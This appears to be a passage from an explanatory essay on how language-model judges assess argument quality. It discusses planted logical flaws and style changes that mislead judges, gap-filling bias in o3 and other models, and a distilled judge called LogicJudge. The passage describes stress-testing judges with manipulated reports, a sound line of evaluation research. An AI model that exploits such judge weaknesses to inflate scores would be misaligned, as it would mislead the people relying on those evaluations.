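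Added length misled judges more consistently than any other style change. Headings and "evidence" labels also had some effect, and words of caution had the least.

Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the 300 instances went to each of the 13 changes (eight flaws and five changes of style). An even split would give about 23 each, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Differences between judges on any one change could easily be due to chance.

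Some style changes may also improve the reasoning. In the published example of spelling out causes, the altered report adds that several forces are "acting together" and presents this as the reason for a claim about innovation. The original mentions the forces and makes the claim but doesn't explicitly connect them. A judge that preferred the altered report could be following the rubric, which rewards explicit links.

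A second measure, the isolation rate, is how often a judge lowers its verdict only on the dimension with the planted flaw. o3 had the highest isolation rate on most dimensions, and Qwen3-Max had the lowest overall. Qwen3-Max may have judged the damaged report worse in general and marked it down on every dimension, including the one with the flaw. That would count as resisting the attack even if the judge couldn't identify the flaw.

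### Did o3 fill in the missing links?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3, which reasons at length before answering, supplies missing links itself, so the damaged report seems as well argued as the original. They consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. The comparison between judges only weakly supports it, because GPT-5 also reasons before it answers and its success rates were much lower.

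To see what filling a gap involves, consider this argument and a version without its warrant:

> Biotech companies are testing more cell samples. Each test involves breaking cells open, and the companies' lysis machines already run at full capacity, so the companies will probably buy more machines.

> Biotech companies are testing more cell samples, so they will probably buy more lysis machines.

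The missing sentence contained two steps in the argument. The first is that these tests involve breaking cells open. Specialists know this, so a writer addressing them could reasonably leave it out, and filling it in is a charitable reading. The second is that the machines have no spare capacity, which nobody can tell from the shorter version. If the machines are idle half the day, the companies can run more tests without buying anything, so a judge that assumes they are fully used has made up a fact the conclusion depends on.

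Charity needs limits because adding a premise can make any argument valid. Ryu and colleagues use a connecting premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which makes the conclusion follow. The broken bike lane argument also becomes valid if we add the premise "if injuries fell equally on both groups of streets, then the lanes cut injuries", but nobody should accept that premise.

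*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) limits such repairs by requiring annotators to identify a recognised argumentation scheme that justifies the step. This stops them from inventing whatever would help, but it can't show that the added premise is true. The lysis argument, for example, fits a familiar cause-to-effect scheme whether or not the machines have spare capacity. A fair judge should fill a gap only with something the intended readers already accept or the report says elsewhere. If the conclusion depends on anything else, the judge should say so and lower the mark.

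Other judges accept arguments with gaps too. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that combined two facts but left out the rule connecting them to the conclusion. A formal checking program rejected the step, but the language model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias. The missing rule was among the premises supplied with the problem, so the conclusion did follow from the available information, although the judges were wrong to accept the proof as written.

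In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found that four small judges passed 78% to 99% of mathematical solutions with a required step deleted. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step, not much more than the 2.0% of intact solutions it flagged. Madiraju points out that the judges only had to say whether the answer followed, so passing a solution was defensible if a reader could infer the missing step.

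Neither result shows that reasoning causes the repairs, and newer evidence suggests that it can reduce them. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) examined published rules for grading diabetic eye disease. The English rules give no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only abnormality is a fatty deposit, because the lowest grade requires no signs of disease and the next counts such a deposit only alongside other signs. When language models answered without deliberating, they silently repaired most of the gaps and overlaps they were given, even when told to read literally. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the defects far more often, and in two models deliberation made silent repairs less common. Applying a grading rule is different from judging a report, so these results don't rule out Zhao and colleagues' explanation for o3, but they count against a general claim that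 reasoning makes models hide gaps.

o3 may also have simply overlooked the missing links. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If o3 repairs gaps | If o3 overlooks them |
|---|---|---|
| Read its reasoning on the flaws it missed | It states the missing link | It doesn't discuss the link |
| Remove links that are easy or impossible to guess | It misses more of the easy ones | It misses both about equally |
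| Vary how long it reasons | More reasoning leads to more misses | More reasoning leads to fewer misses or makes no difference |

In the second test, a judge might also produce more misses on the easy links if it notices that they are absent but decides that this doesn't matter. Its written reasoning could help distinguish this from filling in the link without noticing. Telling the judge not to supply missing premises would be less informative, because the instruction could also make an inattentive judge look more carefully. Any of these tests should also include intact reports, to measure false positives.

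In ReportLogic, Claude saw both versions before writing the rubric, so its question about warrants may have pointed to the missing link. A judge prompted this way is less likely to overlook that link's absence, which slightly favours the repair explanation. But Claude may not have noticed the absence either.

### LogicJudge

Zhao and colleagues also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its labels came from o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from people. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models favoured the same report, whichever order the two reports appeared in. This left 29,712 training pairs.

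The human labels were used only for testing. Here is how often each judge picked the same winner as the annotators in both orders:

| Judge | Research benchmark (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Majority vote of the three teachers | 66.7% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
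| o3 | 63.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |

LogicJudge came first on all three sets, but its lead over the runner-up was small, and on the research benchmark it was a single pair. It is still impressive that a fairly small, open model matched or beat the larger models used to train it.

Requiring the teachers to agree removes many individual mistakes but keeps the ones they share. If all three teachers fill in a missing warrant themselves and prefer the wrong report, LogicJudge learns to prefer it too. The filter also discards pairs the teachers disagree on, which may include many of the subtle gaps that a judge most needs to learn about.

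LogicJudge nevertheless resisted most planted flaws, and when it detected a missing warrant, it usually lowered its verdict on the right dimension. It did worst on longer reports and on flaws in local coherence. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness on local coherence to training explanations too brief to identify the faulty sentences. LogicJudge could also have inherited this weakness from o3, which shared it. Training another version without o3's labels would help show which explanation is right.
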